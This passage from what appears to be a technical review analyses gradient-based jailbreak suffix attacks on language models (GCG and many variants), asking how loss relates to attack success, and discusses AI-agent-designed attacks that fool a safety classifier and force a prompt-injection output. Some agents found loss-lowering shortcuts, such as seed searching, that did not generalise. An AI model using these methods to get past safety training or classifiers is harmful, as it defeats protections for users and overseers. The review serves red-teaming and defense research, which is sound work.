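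Search time also fell by more than half, from 471 minutes to 195 for GCG. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the staged search, but 500 steps should take about the same time in either arrangement. The implementations may differ, or the short runs may share the hardware more efficiently. In a second set of experiments, which optimized suffixes on Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, the gains on that model were 10.5 points for GCG, 55.0 for MC-GCG and 1.0 for GJO. According to a note in the paper, the standard deviations for these results are placeholders, so readers cannot judge the small GJO gain.

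### Iterated local search

Iterated local search keeps most of the previous run's result, whereas a restart discards it all. The method runs a local search until it stalls, changes part of the result at random, and runs the local search again from there. An outer acceptance rule then determines whether to continue from the new end point or return to the old one, while an inner rule applies to each step of the local search. By design, the random change usually raises the loss, so a trace of every step shows regression even if the outer rule accepts only improvements.

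If the perturbation is too small, the local search soon returns to the suffix it started from. In GCG, a single swap could undo a change to one token. If the perturbation is too large, the method becomes a random restart. Lourenço, Martin and Stützle argue in *Iterated Local Search* that random restarts become less useful as problems grow, because different runs end at increasingly similar objective values. Independent runs almost never find the better solutions that still exist.

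After two minutes of searching for a short round trip through 5,915 cities, random restarts gave routes 6.90% longer than the best known. Iterated local search gave routes 2.13% longer when it always accepted the new end point, and 0.66% longer when it accepted only improvements. It did better partly because it could repair a slightly changed route quickly, which let it run about 260 times as many local searches as random restarts.

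Accepting only improvements worked poorly on another problem, assigning facilities to locations. In one case with 30 facilities, where each random change moved three of them, it gave an average excess cost of 2.51, compared with 0.77 for random restarts. Accepting every new end point, with the same changes and the same local search, reduced the excess to 0.0. Lourenço and colleagues also got 0.0 with a rule that accepts only improvements but restarts after a long stall. Because these experiments change only the outer acceptance rule, they are unusually clear evidence that the best rule depends on the problem.

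### Escape mechanisms designed by AI agents

The Claude agent in *Claudini* added several mechanisms of this kind after tuning stopped producing gains. The study describes them as the main source of new ideas in its runs, though iterated local search is decades old in optimization. In the run on random targets, most of them built on ADC, an attack that replaces each token with a weighted mixture of tokens and gradually forces the mixture towards a single token. ADC optimizes several suffixes in parallel, each from its own random start.

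One mechanism counts the steps since each parallel search last improved and, if a search stalls for too long, randomly replaces some of that search's tokens. A refinement restores the search's best state first, so that the random change does not start from a worse one. Another mechanism treats the parallel searches as a small population and copies the best over the worst. The table gives the lowest training loss each approach reached on Qwen2.5-7B and the number of additional versions in which the agent changed only the settings.

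| Approach | Settings-only versions | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| ADC with a summed loss and gradient scaling, no added escape mechanism | 46 | 0.116 |
| Random replacement after a stall | 21 | 0.369 |
| Restore the best state, then perturb | 5 | 0.899 |
| Copy the best search over the worst | 0 | 1.573 |

None of the escape mechanisms beat the version without one. Restoring the best state before perturbing it gave more than twice the loss of perturbing the current state, even though it seems like an obvious improvement. However, the approaches with more tuning always had lower loss, from the best with 46 versions that changed only settings to the worst with none. The mechanisms may have failed, or the agent may not have spent enough time on them. A fair comparison would give each approach the same number of trials.

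Two earlier versions in the same run also provide no evidence that restarts help. The agent's initial attack combined GCG with several restarts, a rule for responding to stalls and other techniques, and reached a loss of 5.241. A simpler version with a single start reached 4.150, but it also dropped some of the other techniques, so the restarts may not explain the initial attack's higher loss.

Iterated local search had mixed results in the two runs against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. In the first run, the agent let the search converge, changed a few tokens, refined the result briefly and accepted it only if it was better. This method reached a training loss of 2.125, compared with 1.188 for the best version of a simpler attack that gradually reduced the randomness of its proposals. The simpler attack had 26 versions that changed only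 its settings, and the iterated search had none. But the iterated search also did worse than the attack both were developed from, which reached 1.836 with six such versions.

The best attack from the second run does use iterated local search. After the elitist opening phase described earlier, it returns to the best-seen suffix and perturbs it about 30 times over the rest of the budget, with smaller changes towards the end. It succeeded on 32 of 40 test requests (80%), while the best attack from the first run, which has no such mechanism, succeeded on 30 (75%). The two attacks also differ in how they propose candidates, and *Claudini* does not report results for the second run's attack without perturbations.

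## When a lower loss is not a better attack

Every acceptance rule described so far treats a lower loss as progress, but defenders measure attacks by ASR. Preventing loss regression should raise ASR only if suffixes with a lower loss succeed more often, if this is still true late in a run, and if it carries over to requests and models that the search did not use.

A rough estimate shows how much depends on this. For small differences in loss, returning the best-seen suffix instead of the last one changes ASR by about

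$$\Delta\text{ASR} \approx \text{final gap} \times \text{ASR gained per unit of loss removed}$$

Suppose the final gap in loss is 0.2. If ASR rises by 5 points for every 0.1 drop in loss, closing the gap would raise ASR by 10 points. If ASR rises by only half a point per 0.1, closing the gap would raise it by one point, which few experiments could detect.

### Low-loss suffixes that fail

Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, ran GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat separately for 30 requests, with 1,000 steps and 256 candidates per step. The lowest-loss suffix from each run worked for 20% of the requests. When they tested every candidate that GCG had evaluated, at least one worked for 77% of the requests. Each of those requests had an average of about 12,300 different successful suffixes, or roughly 5% of the candidates.

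The 77% figure allows a huge number of attempts per request, so it isn't a fair measure of the attack's strength. The 20% figure is more informative. Liao and Sun say GCG continues from the lowest-loss suffix found so far, which is the elitist rule. If their code matches that description, the search's loss never rose and it returned the lowest-loss suffix it found, but it still failed on four out of five requests. In most of those failures, it had already evaluated a suffix that worked.

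They trace many failures to the first target token, whose loss can be high while the average over the whole target is low. Suppose a harmless target has 20 tokens. Suffix A gives the first token a probability of 0.1 and each of the others 0.99, an average loss of 0.12 per token. Suffix B gives the first token 0.6 and each of the others 0.85, an average of 0.18. A has the lower loss, but with B every target token is the most likely one at its position, so a model that always outputs the most likely token will reproduce the target. With A, the model will almost certainly begin with a different token, perhaps the start of a refusal, and continue from there.

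A search that scores only the first token can force that token without producing a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues warned that a suffix could make "Sure" likely by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke. Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose random search optimizes the first token, found that even when the search forced that token, the judge often did not count the rest of the answer as harmful. When they tested different suffix lengths on Gemma-7B, the 60-token suffixes had the lowest attack success rate but not the lowest average log-probability for the first token.

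The loss is still useful. Liao and Sun also observed that suffixes with a lower loss were more likely to succeed. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) optimizes whole prompts instead of suffixes, and its successful attempts on average started and ended with a lower loss than its failed ones. Even when the loss stayed high in absolute terms, it could help identify the more promising attempts.

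Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, tested more directly whether suffixes with lower loss have higher ASR. They sampled 50 suffixes at every 25th step of a 500-step GCG run and measured the ASR of each. Neither the most successful suffix overall nor the most successful one from the last step had the lowest loss, and for the last step this was true under two different judges. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if lower loss and higher ASR had a correlation of 0.5 among 50 suffixes, with both normally distributed, the suffix with the lowest loss would have the highest ASR only about one time in seven. A correlation over all the sampled suffixes, from several runs, would be more informative than checking whether the most successful suffix has the lowest loss.

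Whether a lower loss means a better attack also depends on the judge. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* tracked the harmfulness of answers during GCG runs and found that optimization mainly made full refusals rarer. Among the answers that weren't refusals, average harmfulness barely changed. Scores from a judge that checks for refusal phrases should therefore track the loss more closely than scores from one that rates how harmful an answer is. This may partly explain why T-GCG beat GCG under one kind of judge and lost under the other.

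### GJO changes what the loss rewards

If the loss ranks suffixes badly, an attacker can change the loss. In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual target unnecessarily requires an opening phrase that the model might not choose even when it complies, and unnecessarily penalizes harmless variations later in the target, such as different formatting. Their method, Guided Jailbreaking Optimization (GJO), states the desired opening in the prompt and computes the loss on only the first two target tokens. It also puts the optimized tokens before the request instead of after it. GJO keeps GCG's batch-minimum acceptance rule.

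Yang and colleagues optimized one universal prompt on 20 requests from HarmBench and tested it on 200. The table gives mean ASRs on the model they optimized against, with standard deviations over three runs in brackets.

| Version | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, with an opening phrase adapted to each model | 31.5% (27.6) | 50.8% (14.7) |
| Two-token loss, opening not stated in the prompt | 25.8% (19.6) | 20.7% (7.6) |
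| Opening stated in the prompt, loss on the full target | 51.0% (25.3) | 81.7% (1.2) |
| GJO | 85.2% (0.3) | 77.8% (1.5) |

Stating the opening in the prompt helped on both models. Shortening the loss as well helped on Llama 3 but not on Llama 2. GJO therefore gained 54 and 27 points over GCG without changing how the search responds to a rise in loss.

These experiments do not show that loss and success are unrelated. On Llama 3, GJO kept the loss on the target between 0.04 and 0.24 for most of the run, the range Yang and colleagues measured for the model's own answers to harmless requests. GCG's loss stayed well above that range even after its prompt had started to work. GJO also had the higher ASR, but GCG's successes show that an attack can work at a loss that looks high. Geisler and colleagues replaced the likelihood of a fixed target with the probability that a judge calls the model's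 answer harmful.

### TACS looks beyond the current loss

Xiao (2026), in *TACS*, keeps GCG's proposals and changes the acceptance rule. The argument is that picking the candidate with the lowest current loss is short-sighted, because that candidate may leave little room for further improvement. Xiao calls this a form of reward hacking, in which a search exploits the flaws of a stand-in measure instead of achieving the real goal. TACS, short for Trajectory-Aware Candidate Selection, gives each candidate $a$ the score

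$$E(a) = L_{\text{now}}(a) + \beta\,L_{\text{first}}(a) - \gamma\,\Delta(a)$$

and prefers low scores. $L_{\text{now}}$ is the usual loss, averaged over the target tokens and the training requests. $L_{\text{first}}$ is the loss on the beginning of the target only. The look-ahead term $\Delta$ estimates how much the next step could lower the loss if the search moved to $a$. Xiao derives it from gradient statistics for the edited position and the new token, but gives neither an exact formula nor the values of the weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

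A correction then limits the look-ahead term's influence on the search. TACS builds a reference score from the two losses alone and trains a small classifier to distinguish candidates that the full score favours from those that the reference score favours. The more a candidate resembles those the full score favours, the larger its penalty. After a warm-up period that uses GCG's rule, the search moves to the candidate with the lowest corrected score.

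Suppose the current suffix has a loss of 0.52, and let $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=1$. These numbers are invented.

| Candidate | $L_{\text{now}}$ | $L_{\text{first}}$ | $\Delta$ | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Q | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.54 |

GCG would move to P, which lowers the loss, while TACS, without the correction, would move to Q, which raises it. TACS never compares a candidate with the current suffix, so its loss rises whenever GCG's would on the same batch, and sometimes when GCG's would fall. It also returns its last suffix, even if an earlier one had a lower loss. If this rule produces much stronger attacks, loss regression can't be GCG's main limitation.

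The experiments follow those of Yang and colleagues, with 20 training requests and 200 test requests from HarmBench, 500 steps, and batches of 128. Xiao reports these results for suffixes optimized on Llama-3-8B:

| Method | ASR on Llama-3-8B | Average ASR on seven other models |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.5% | 11% |
| GJO | 61.5% | 40% |
| TACS without the look-ahead term | 80.5% | 43% |
| TACS without the correction | 89.5% | 47% |
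| TACS | 96.0% | 50% |

### After step 350

Xiao also plots loss and ASR over these runs. For both GCG and GJO, the loss kept falling after about step 350, while ASR hardly moved. TACS did not always have the lowest loss, but its ASR rose earlier and kept rising.

This is the most direct evidence on the second premise, that a lower loss still helps late in a run. In the earlier example of a search whose good swaps become scarce, over 90% of GCG's regressions came in the second half. If ASR no longer rises as the loss falls by then, closing a small final gap in loss will hardly change ASR. A large rise in loss could still matter, because a jump back to 1.0 may undo successes even if a slow fall from 0.6 to 0.5 changes nothing. But Xiao describes GCG's loss as decreasing steadily, so this search probably had few large regressions for another acceptance rule to prevent.

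The plateau could occur even if GCG picks the right candidates. Once a request's loss is low enough for the attack to succeed, lowering it further adds nothing. The average loss can therefore keep falling because the search lowers the loss on easy requests, a problem that BOSS's selection criteria address. Suppose four requests have losses of 0.3, 0.4, 2.0 and 2.1, and only the first two succeed. Lowering those two to 0.1 reduces the average from 1.20 to 1.08 but produces no new successes. The search also measures its loss on the 20 training requests, so it may have started to overfit them.

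Testing whether the lowest-loss candidate is a short-sighted choice requires comparing candidates from the same batch, which curves over time don't do. A researcher could continue the search from several candidates in one batch for 50 steps each, then check whether a candidate's starting loss or its TACS score better predicts how each search ends.

### What the ablation leaves unexplained

Removing the look-ahead term, the part that makes TACS "trajectory-aware", lowered its ASR on Llama 3 from 96.0% to 80.5%, which is still 19 points above GJO. Without that term, the full score and the reference score are the same if their weights are equal, so the classifier has nothing to distinguish. The remaining candidate explanation for the 19-point gap is the early-token term, which Xiao never removes by itself.

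According to the paper, all the methods used a two-token target, which leaves little for that term to change. If the "beginning" of the target means both tokens, then $L_{\text{first}}$ equals $L_{\text{now}}$, and adding it multiplies every candidate's loss by $1+\beta$ without changing how the candidates rank. If it means only the first token, the term gives that token more weight than the second. This could help, since the first token matters most, but 19 points would be a large effect for such a small change.

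Random variation is another possible explanation. Xiao reports neither the number of seeds nor any measure of spread. On the same model, Yang and colleagues found standard deviations of 27.6 points for GCG and 25.3 for one partial version of GJO, so single runs of these methods can easily differ by 15 or 20 points. They measured 85.2% for GJO on Llama 3, with almost no variation over three runs, whereas Xiao reports 61.5%. This gap of nearly 24 points is larger than the effect of removing the look-ahead term.

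GJO changes GCG's prompt and objective, although the paper calls it a replacement for GCG's selection rule. Xiao doesn't say whether TACS states the desired opening in the prompt, as GJO does. If so, GJO is the right baseline for measuring the new acceptance rule. Otherwise the right baseline is GCG, and the new rule would account for a 75-point gain.

The results for suffixes optimized on Llama-2-7B raise a more serious problem. Xiao reports an ASR of 77.8% for TACS, up from 64.0% for GJO and 30.8% for GCG. But all nine figures in the TACS column, covering the source model, seven other models and their average, match to the first decimal place the figures that Yang and colleagues had already published for GJO. The sample answers that Xiao attributes to TACS also have the same wording as Yang and colleagues' samples for GJO, and those attributed to GJO have the same wording as their samples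 for GCG. Separate experiments would almost never agree this closely, and Xiao gives no explanation. Until there is one, the Llama 2 results are not evidence for TACS, and the Llama 3 results need an independent replication.

### Requests and models outside the search

The third premise is that a lower loss carries over to requests and models that the search did not use. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) generated 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B with GCG's default settings, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on at least 2% of the requests, but some worked on far more requests than others. The search did not select for this wider success, because it used only the loss on the original request.

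Training on more requests does not remove the problem. In a second experiment, Liao and Sun optimized a universal suffix for Llama 2 on 25 requests and tested it on 30 others. The suffix with the lowest training loss succeeded on 23% of them. When they also tried the best suffix found up to each earlier step, at least one suffix worked on 83%. Some of the increase comes from having many attempts, but earlier suffixes also succeeded on requests where the lowest-loss suffix failed.

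Attacks also transfer unevenly between models. The GJO prompts that Yang and colleagues optimized on Llama 3 succeeded on 85.2% of requests there and 88.2% on Vicuna-7B, but only 21.0% on Llama 2 and 10.7% on Gemma-7B. A slightly lower loss on the source model will hardly matter next to differences this large.

### Claudini's safeguard experiment

*Claudini* seems at first to show that a lower loss makes an attack worse. In its experiment on OpenAI's message classifier, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, the agents developed attacks on one harmful request, and the researchers then tested those attacks on 40 others. LSGM-GCG, listed in the benchmark as I-GCG, is a variant of GCG that rescales gradients inside the model. MAC is Zhang and Wei's momentum attack.

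| Method | Training loss | Test loss | Test ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO-Attack | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| LSGM-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| Agent-designed, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |
| Agent-designed, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |

The three published methods have the lowest training losses and the lowest ASRs. The interpretation depends on what the researchers carried over from training to testing. If they reused the suffix, the published methods overfitted their suffixes to one request. If they carried over only the algorithm and ran it again for every test request, the training loss measures only how well each method did on one request.

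The caption says that all methods "are optimized on a single harmful query", which could mean that either the suffixes or the algorithms were optimized on that query. The rest of the paper suggests it was the algorithms. It sets a compute budget for each attack in the test, explains that the agents write optimization algorithms rather than suffixes, and includes an appendix with ten successful test samples for the best method, each with a different suffix. The table shows that a method's loss on one request is a poor guide to its average loss on 40, and overfitted suffixes are probably not the reason.

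The five methods, however, rank in exactly the same order by test loss as by ASR, which would happen by chance 1 time in 120. When the researchers measured loss on the requests they were attacking, a lower loss went with more successful attacks.

One of the five ASRs is uncertain. An appendix to *Claudini* gives 40% instead of 75% for the best method from the first run, and a table of that run's versions lists its training loss as 1.203 instead of 0.30. The loss figures may come from runs of different lengths, because the same table lists a loss of 4.563 for tuned LSGM-GCG, compared with 0.02 in the main results. The paper doesn't explain why the two ASRs differ. If 40% is correct, the method did no better than MAC despite a test loss about a third as high, and the order of the methods by test loss no longer matches their order by ASR.

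Late in the first run, the agent began searching for random seeds that happened to give a low loss and starting each attempt from the previous best suffix. This lowered the training loss to 0.028, but the gains did not carry over to the test requests, where a seed chosen for a different request gives no advantage.

A method that reaches a low loss on one model may not do so on another. In the experiments with random ten-token targets, one agent-designed method reached an average loss of 0.27 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 7.62 for GCG. On Llama-2-7B, it reached only 4.49, slightly worse than GCG's 4.15, even though the agent had also used Llama 2 during development.

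### When the goal is an exact string

Most of these failures arise because the target is only a proxy for what the attacker wants. When the attacker wants the string itself, the objection mostly doesn't apply. A regression back above a loss of log 2 can then turn a certain success into a failure, so the acceptance and return rules directly affect ASR.

In the safeguard experiment, the target is a short fixed output that skips the model's reasoning and labels the message safe, so reproducing the target is nearly the same as fooling the classifier. This probably explains why test loss and ASR agree so well.

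*Claudini* also tested whether attacks could force an exact string through prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes for someone else. The attack had to make Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore such instructions, answer "Hacked" on 50 harmless tasks. The best agent-designed methods succeeded on 100% of the tasks, and the strongest earlier method, after tuning, succeeded on 82%. The agents had developed their methods on other models, only by lowering the loss on random strings. In this case, better optimization of the loss did produce a stronger attack on a new model and task.

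A low loss can come from a shortcut. One GPT-5.5 agent noticed that the suffix was longer than the random target, so the search could start from a suffix that already contained the target. The resulting method had an average test loss of 0.04, lower than any other agent's, but it did worse on the injection task than the tuned earlier method.

A method that does well at producing harmful answers can be poor at forcing a model to output a given string. In the random-target benchmark, a version of Geisler and colleagues' attack ended with an average loss of about 16, compared with 4.43 for GCG. The benchmark had replaced the judge central to their method with a count of matching tokens, so the result is weak evidence about the original attack.

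## Where reported gains come from

Papers on new attacks usually compare the suffix that the new method returns with the one that GCG returns. Part of the difference may come only from which suffix each method hands over at the end. Suppose GCG's last suffix has a loss of 1.20, the best suffix it saw has a loss of 0.90, and a new variant returns its best-seen suffix, with a loss of 0.80. The reported gain of 0.40 has two parts:

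$$\underbrace{1.20-0.80}_{\text{reported gain}} = \underbrace{(1.20-0.90)}_{\text{return effect}} + \underbrace{(0.90-0.80)}_{\text{path effect}}$$

The return effect is GCG's final gap. Here it makes up three quarters of the gain, and GCG could have achieved that part of the gain by storing one extra suffix. The path effect compares the best suffixes evaluated in the two searches, so it measures whether the variant searched better.

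If the variant also returns its last suffix, its own final gap reduces its reported gain. With a last loss of 0.95, the variant's reported gain would be 0.25, which is GCG's gap of 0.30, minus the variant's gap of 0.15, plus the same path effect of 0.10.

A researcher can split a gain in ASR in the same way by judging GCG's last suffix, GCG's best-seen suffix and the variant's suffix for each request. If both attacks stop at their first success, the return effect is zero.

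The path effect still combines the effects of everything that changes the course of the search, including the starting point, the objective, the proposals, the acceptance rule and the budget. If the variant has a different objective, its losses aren't comparable with GCG's, so the split is only meaningful for ASR.

### What five variants change

Five methods derived from GCG show how many of these parts one paper can change. MC-GCG comes from *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2024), and LSGM-GCG comes from *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (Li, Guo and colleagues). MAC is Zhang and Wei's momentum attack. MAGIC and Faster-GCG come from two different groups led by authors named Li. The table describes the 2026 version of Faster-GCG.

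| Attack | Objective | Start | Proposal rule | Acceptance rule | Return rule | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-GCG | Longer target | Suffix from an easier request | Merges the best single swaps | Batch-minimum | Last suffix | 7 extra evaluations per step |
| LSGM-GCG | Same | Same | Rescales the gradient | Batch-minimum | Same | Same |
| MAC | Same | Same | Averages gradients over steps | Batch-minimum | Last suffix; also reports the best step | 20 steps for both attacks |
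| MAGIC | Same | Same | Edits several selected positions | Batch-minimum | Last suffix | Same |
| Faster-GCG | Same | Same | Distance penalty, biased sampling, record of past suffixes | Batch-minimum | Tests the ten lowest-loss suffixes | 64 candidates per step |

All five attacks use GCG's acceptance rule, so none of their gains can come from improving it. The next table lists the gains from the papers' own tests, which used Llama-2-7B-Chat unless the table names another model.

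| Attack | Change tested | ASR of GCG | ASR with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-GCG | Longer target only | 54% | 82% |
| MC-GCG | Merged swaps only | 54% | 72% |
| MC-GCG | Borrowed start only | 54% | 68% |
| MC-GCG | All three | 54% | 100% |
| LSGM-GCG | Rescaled gradient | 38% | 62% |
| MAC, one suffix per request, Vicuna-7B | Averaged gradient | 75.0% | 76.6% |
| MAC, universal suffix, Vicuna-7B | Averaged gradient | 38.1% | 48.6% |
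| MAGIC | Position filter and multi-token edits | 54% | 74% |
| Faster-GCG | All three proposal changes | 58.2% | 66.0% |

LSGM-GCG is the cleanest case because it changes only the gradient that ranks the candidates. Each transformer block adds a module's output to the block's input, so the gradient flows back both through the module and around it. In most blocks, these two parts of the gradient partly oppose each other. LSGM-GCG scales down the part that comes through the modules. On 100 requests, this raised the share of suffixes that forced the exact target from 54% to 72%. When Li and colleagues scaled down the other part instead, both this share and the ASR fell to zero. Changing only the proposals, with the acceptance rule fixed, could therefore improve the attack considerably or make it fail completely.

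The evidence for MAC is much weaker. In the single-request experiment, the 1.6-point gain has a standard error of about 1.1, and the 76.6% result is the best of four momentum settings. For universal suffixes, the 10.5-point gain has a standard error of about 7.7 if the runs are independent. Picking the best step afterwards adds over 34 points to either attack's ASR, far more than momentum does.

Differences in which suffix each attack returns have almost no effect on Faster-GCG's comparison, because Li and colleagues judged the ten lowest-loss suffixes from every GCG-type attack and kept the best score for each request. Faster-GCG's distance penalty discourages swaps to tokens far from the current one, where the gradient is least reliable. Adding this penalty to the attack's other two changes raised the attack success rate by 6.8 points, while adding biased sampling to the other two raised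 it by 2.1 points.

### Fewer regressions under the same rule

A variant can regress less often than GCG without changing the acceptance rule. MC-GCG takes the best single swaps in the batch and merges them one at a time. Its first candidate, $m_1$, contains only the best swap, $m_2$ contains the best two, and so on up to $m_7$. It then moves to the merged candidate with the lowest loss. Since $m_1$ is the suffix that GCG would have chosen from the same batch $C_t$,

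$$\min_i \mathcal{L}(m_i) \le \min_{c \in C_t} \mathcal{L}(c)$$

Starting from the same suffix and batch, MC-GCG never ends a step at a higher loss than GCG would. Its loss rises only if the best single swap and all the merged candidates have a higher loss than the current suffix.

Merging swaps probably gives little protection against regression late in a run, when it would be most useful. Early in a run, many swaps lower the loss, and merging several of them lowers it further, but GCG rarely regresses then anyway. Later, a batch may contain no improving swap, and merging several harmful swaps will seldom produce a good suffix. MC-GCG may even regress more often than GCG over a run of fixed length, because it sooner reaches the stage where good swaps are scarce. Loss traces would settle this, but the ablation results include only ASR and the number of iterations.

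### Gains that do not add up

Jia and colleagues tested their three changes to GCG separately and then together. The separate gains of 28, 18 and 14 points must overlap, because adding them to GCG's 54% would give 114%. Testing the changes one at a time can't show how they overlap.

In the MAGIC experiments, Li and colleagues crossed the two changes to the target and the start with three ways of updating the suffix. The table gives ASRs on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

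| Target and start | GCG's updates | MC-GCG's updates | MAGIC's updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard target and start | 54% | 72% | 74% |
| Longer target | 82% | 62% | 64% |
| Borrowed start | 68% | 98% | 100% |
| Both | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Replacing GCG's updates with MC-GCG's raises ASR by 18 points in the standard setting and by 30 with a borrowed start, but lowers it by 20 with the longer target. The longer target raises plain GCG's ASR by 28 points and lowers ASR by 10 points for each of the other two attacks. A gain such as the 18 points from merged swaps therefore applies only to the target and start used to measure it.

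These results come from 50 requests, so the difference between two cells has a standard error of up to 10 points. Five cells match Jia and colleagues' figures exactly, including the average number of iterations. Li and colleagues probably reused those results, in which case the table mixes runs from two groups.

Starting from a suffix produced by an earlier run had the largest effect on speed, by itself cutting GCG's average from 510 iterations to 64. Part of the work had moved to that earlier run, but this adds little per request when many requests share the suffix. A 1,000-step preparatory run would add only 20 steps per request over 50 requests.

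MAGIC's gains also depend on the attack it modifies. Adding its updates raised GCG's attack success rate from 54% to 74% and MAC's from 56% to 70%. The rate stayed at 60% for Zhao and colleagues' screening method and at 100% for the complete MC-GCG attack, though MC-GCG's average number of iterations fell from 55 to 23.

MC-GCG's advantage has not carried over to newer models. When Li and colleagues tested Faster-GCG, they also ran GCG and the complete MC-GCG attack on five models with the same number of steps and candidates.

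| Attack | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 58.2% | 47.7% | 80.6% | 64.5% | 77.9% |
| MC-GCG | 89.6% | 43.1% | 77.1% | 56.1% | 58.2% |

MC-GCG was 31 points ahead on Llama 2 and behind on the other four models. On Llama 2, it began at a loss of 0.567 because of the borrowed starting point. Either that starting point or the longer target may suit the model unusually well, since Jia and colleagues chose both partly through experiments on Llama 2.

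Changes to the setup can also raise ASR more than changes to the search. Averaged over the five models, Faster-GCG's new proposals raised ASR by 3.7 points over GCG. Doubling the suffix length and moving the suffix in front of the request raised ASR by a further 8.6 points.

### Thirty-three attacks on random targets

*Claudini* removes many of these differences by giving every attack the same task. Each attack has to force random ten-token targets with a 15-token suffix and no other text apart from the chat formatting. Each run gets $10^{17}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs). *Claudini* estimates a forward pass at $2N$ FLOPs per token, where $N$ is the number of model parameters outside the embeddings, and a backward pass at twice that. For 25 tokens on a 7-billion-parameter model, the budget allows roughly 300,000 evaluations, or somewhat fewer with the chat formatting included, which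 is close to the 256,000 in an original GCG run.

The table lists the mean losses of selected attacks over five models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. It also shows the losses after 100 rounds of automated tuning on Qwen-2.5-7B. *Claudini* gives results on new targets only for the 12 best tuned attacks.

| Attack | Default settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSGM-GCG (gradient rescaling only) | 3.23 | 2.97 |
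| TAO-Attack | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| MAC | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| MC-GCG | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| MAGIC | 5.18 | 4.56 |
| T-GCG | 9.95 | – |
| Faster-GCG | 10.8 | – |
| BEAST | 13.58 | – |

The loss values are evidently averages per target token. A model that gave each of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens the same probability would have an average loss of $\ln 32{,}000$, or about 10.4. On Llama 2, T-GCG reached 9.69 and BEAST 11.34, so neither did much better than no attack. GCG's 4.15 on the same model corresponds to a typical probability of about 1.6% per target token, so it made real progress but was still far from forcing the whole target.

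The differences between the better attacks are modest compared with the spread of their results. On Qwen-2.5-7B, GCG's loss averaged 7.62 with a standard deviation of 1.9, and MC-GCG's averaged 6.58 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The reliability of MC-GCG's overall lead of 0.55 depends on the number of test runs. If the runs are independent, the lead's standard error would be about 0.30 with ten runs per model and 0.09 with a hundred. Comparing the attacks target by target would probably reduce the standard error.

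A single model can also change an attack's rank. Mask-GCG, a GCG variant that learns which suffix positions matter, has a mean loss of 5.62, compared with 4.43 for GCG. The gap comes from Gemma-7B, where Mask-GCG's loss is 12.34. Over the other four models, Mask-GCG averages 3.94 and GCG 4.28.

*Claudini* also removed components designed for jailbreaks, such as judges, refusal penalties, extra weight on the first target token and TAO-Attack's two-stage objective. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often these attacks succeed on harmful requests, as *Claudini* warns. They are more useful for comparing proposal and acceptance rules. MC-GCG's longer target and borrowed start have no counterpart in random strings, so its lead over GCG must come mainly from the merged swaps.

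Faster-GCG's result in *Claudini* is harder to reconcile with its developers' own evidence. Its loss there is more than twice GCG's, but its developers found that it beat GCG on all five models they tested. *Claudini* probably used the original 2024 version, which tried candidates in a fixed order. Faster-GCG's settings may also work better when the target is a likely opening for a response than when it is a random string. Faster-GCG can therefore do better or worse than GCG depending on the version and the task.

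### Return rules and T-GCG in the benchmark

The methods in *Claudini* differ in which suffix they return. Its version of BEAST keeps the best full-length suffix from any of its runs. The pseudocode for the agents' ADC-based methods also returns the best-seen suffix, while the code for the best method from the first safeguard experiment returns the last one. Returning the best-seen suffix can only lower the reported loss, so it can't explain BEAST's poor result. It could exaggerate an attack's lead over one that returns its last suffix. Publishing both the last and best-seen losses for every run would show the size of any exaggeration.

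T-GCG changes the acceptance rule and also randomizes its proposals. Either change could have caused its poor loss of 9.95, so the result is not clear evidence against accepting worse candidates.

The acceptance rule is a plausible cause because its temperature rises with the loss. With the settings that Tan and colleagues tested, the temperature is at least 0.05 at a loss of 10. If single swaps rarely change such a high loss by much, the search would often pass over the best candidate.

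The proposals are an equally plausible cause, because their sampling temperature falls on a schedule designed for 200 steps. With batches of 100, the benchmark's budget would allow about 3,000 steps on a 7-billion-parameter model. If *Claudini* kept that schedule, the temperature was practically zero for most of the run, and the sampler may have kept proposing the same few tokens.

### How much tuning adds

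Tuning lowered GCG's mean loss from 4.43 to 3.26, a larger gain than MC-GCG, MAC or MAGIC achieved over GCG with default settings. GCG's loss fell on all five models, including those not used for tuning. On Llama-2-7B it reached 3.05, lower than the loss of any other published attack in the comparison, tuned or not, and lower than that of the agent-designed methods with the best overall results.

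Tuning both GCG and the variants changes how much better the variants appear. MC-GCG's lead over GCG shrinks from 0.55 to 0.06, and LSGM-GCG's from 1.20 to 0.29. MAC's lead barely changes, from 0.58 to 0.52. TAO-Attack goes from leading by 1.17 to trailing by 0.20. A paper that tunes its own attack but runs GCG with default settings could therefore report a large gain that comes mostly from the tuning.

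Tuned settings don't always carry over to other models or new targets. ADC, which gradually turns mixtures of tokens into single tokens, improved from 8.62 to 5.24 on Qwen-2.5-7B but got worse on Llama-2-7B, from 6.63 to 10.89. TAO-Attack got slightly worse even on new targets for Qwen-2.5-7B, so the tuning probably fitted its settings to the five training targets.

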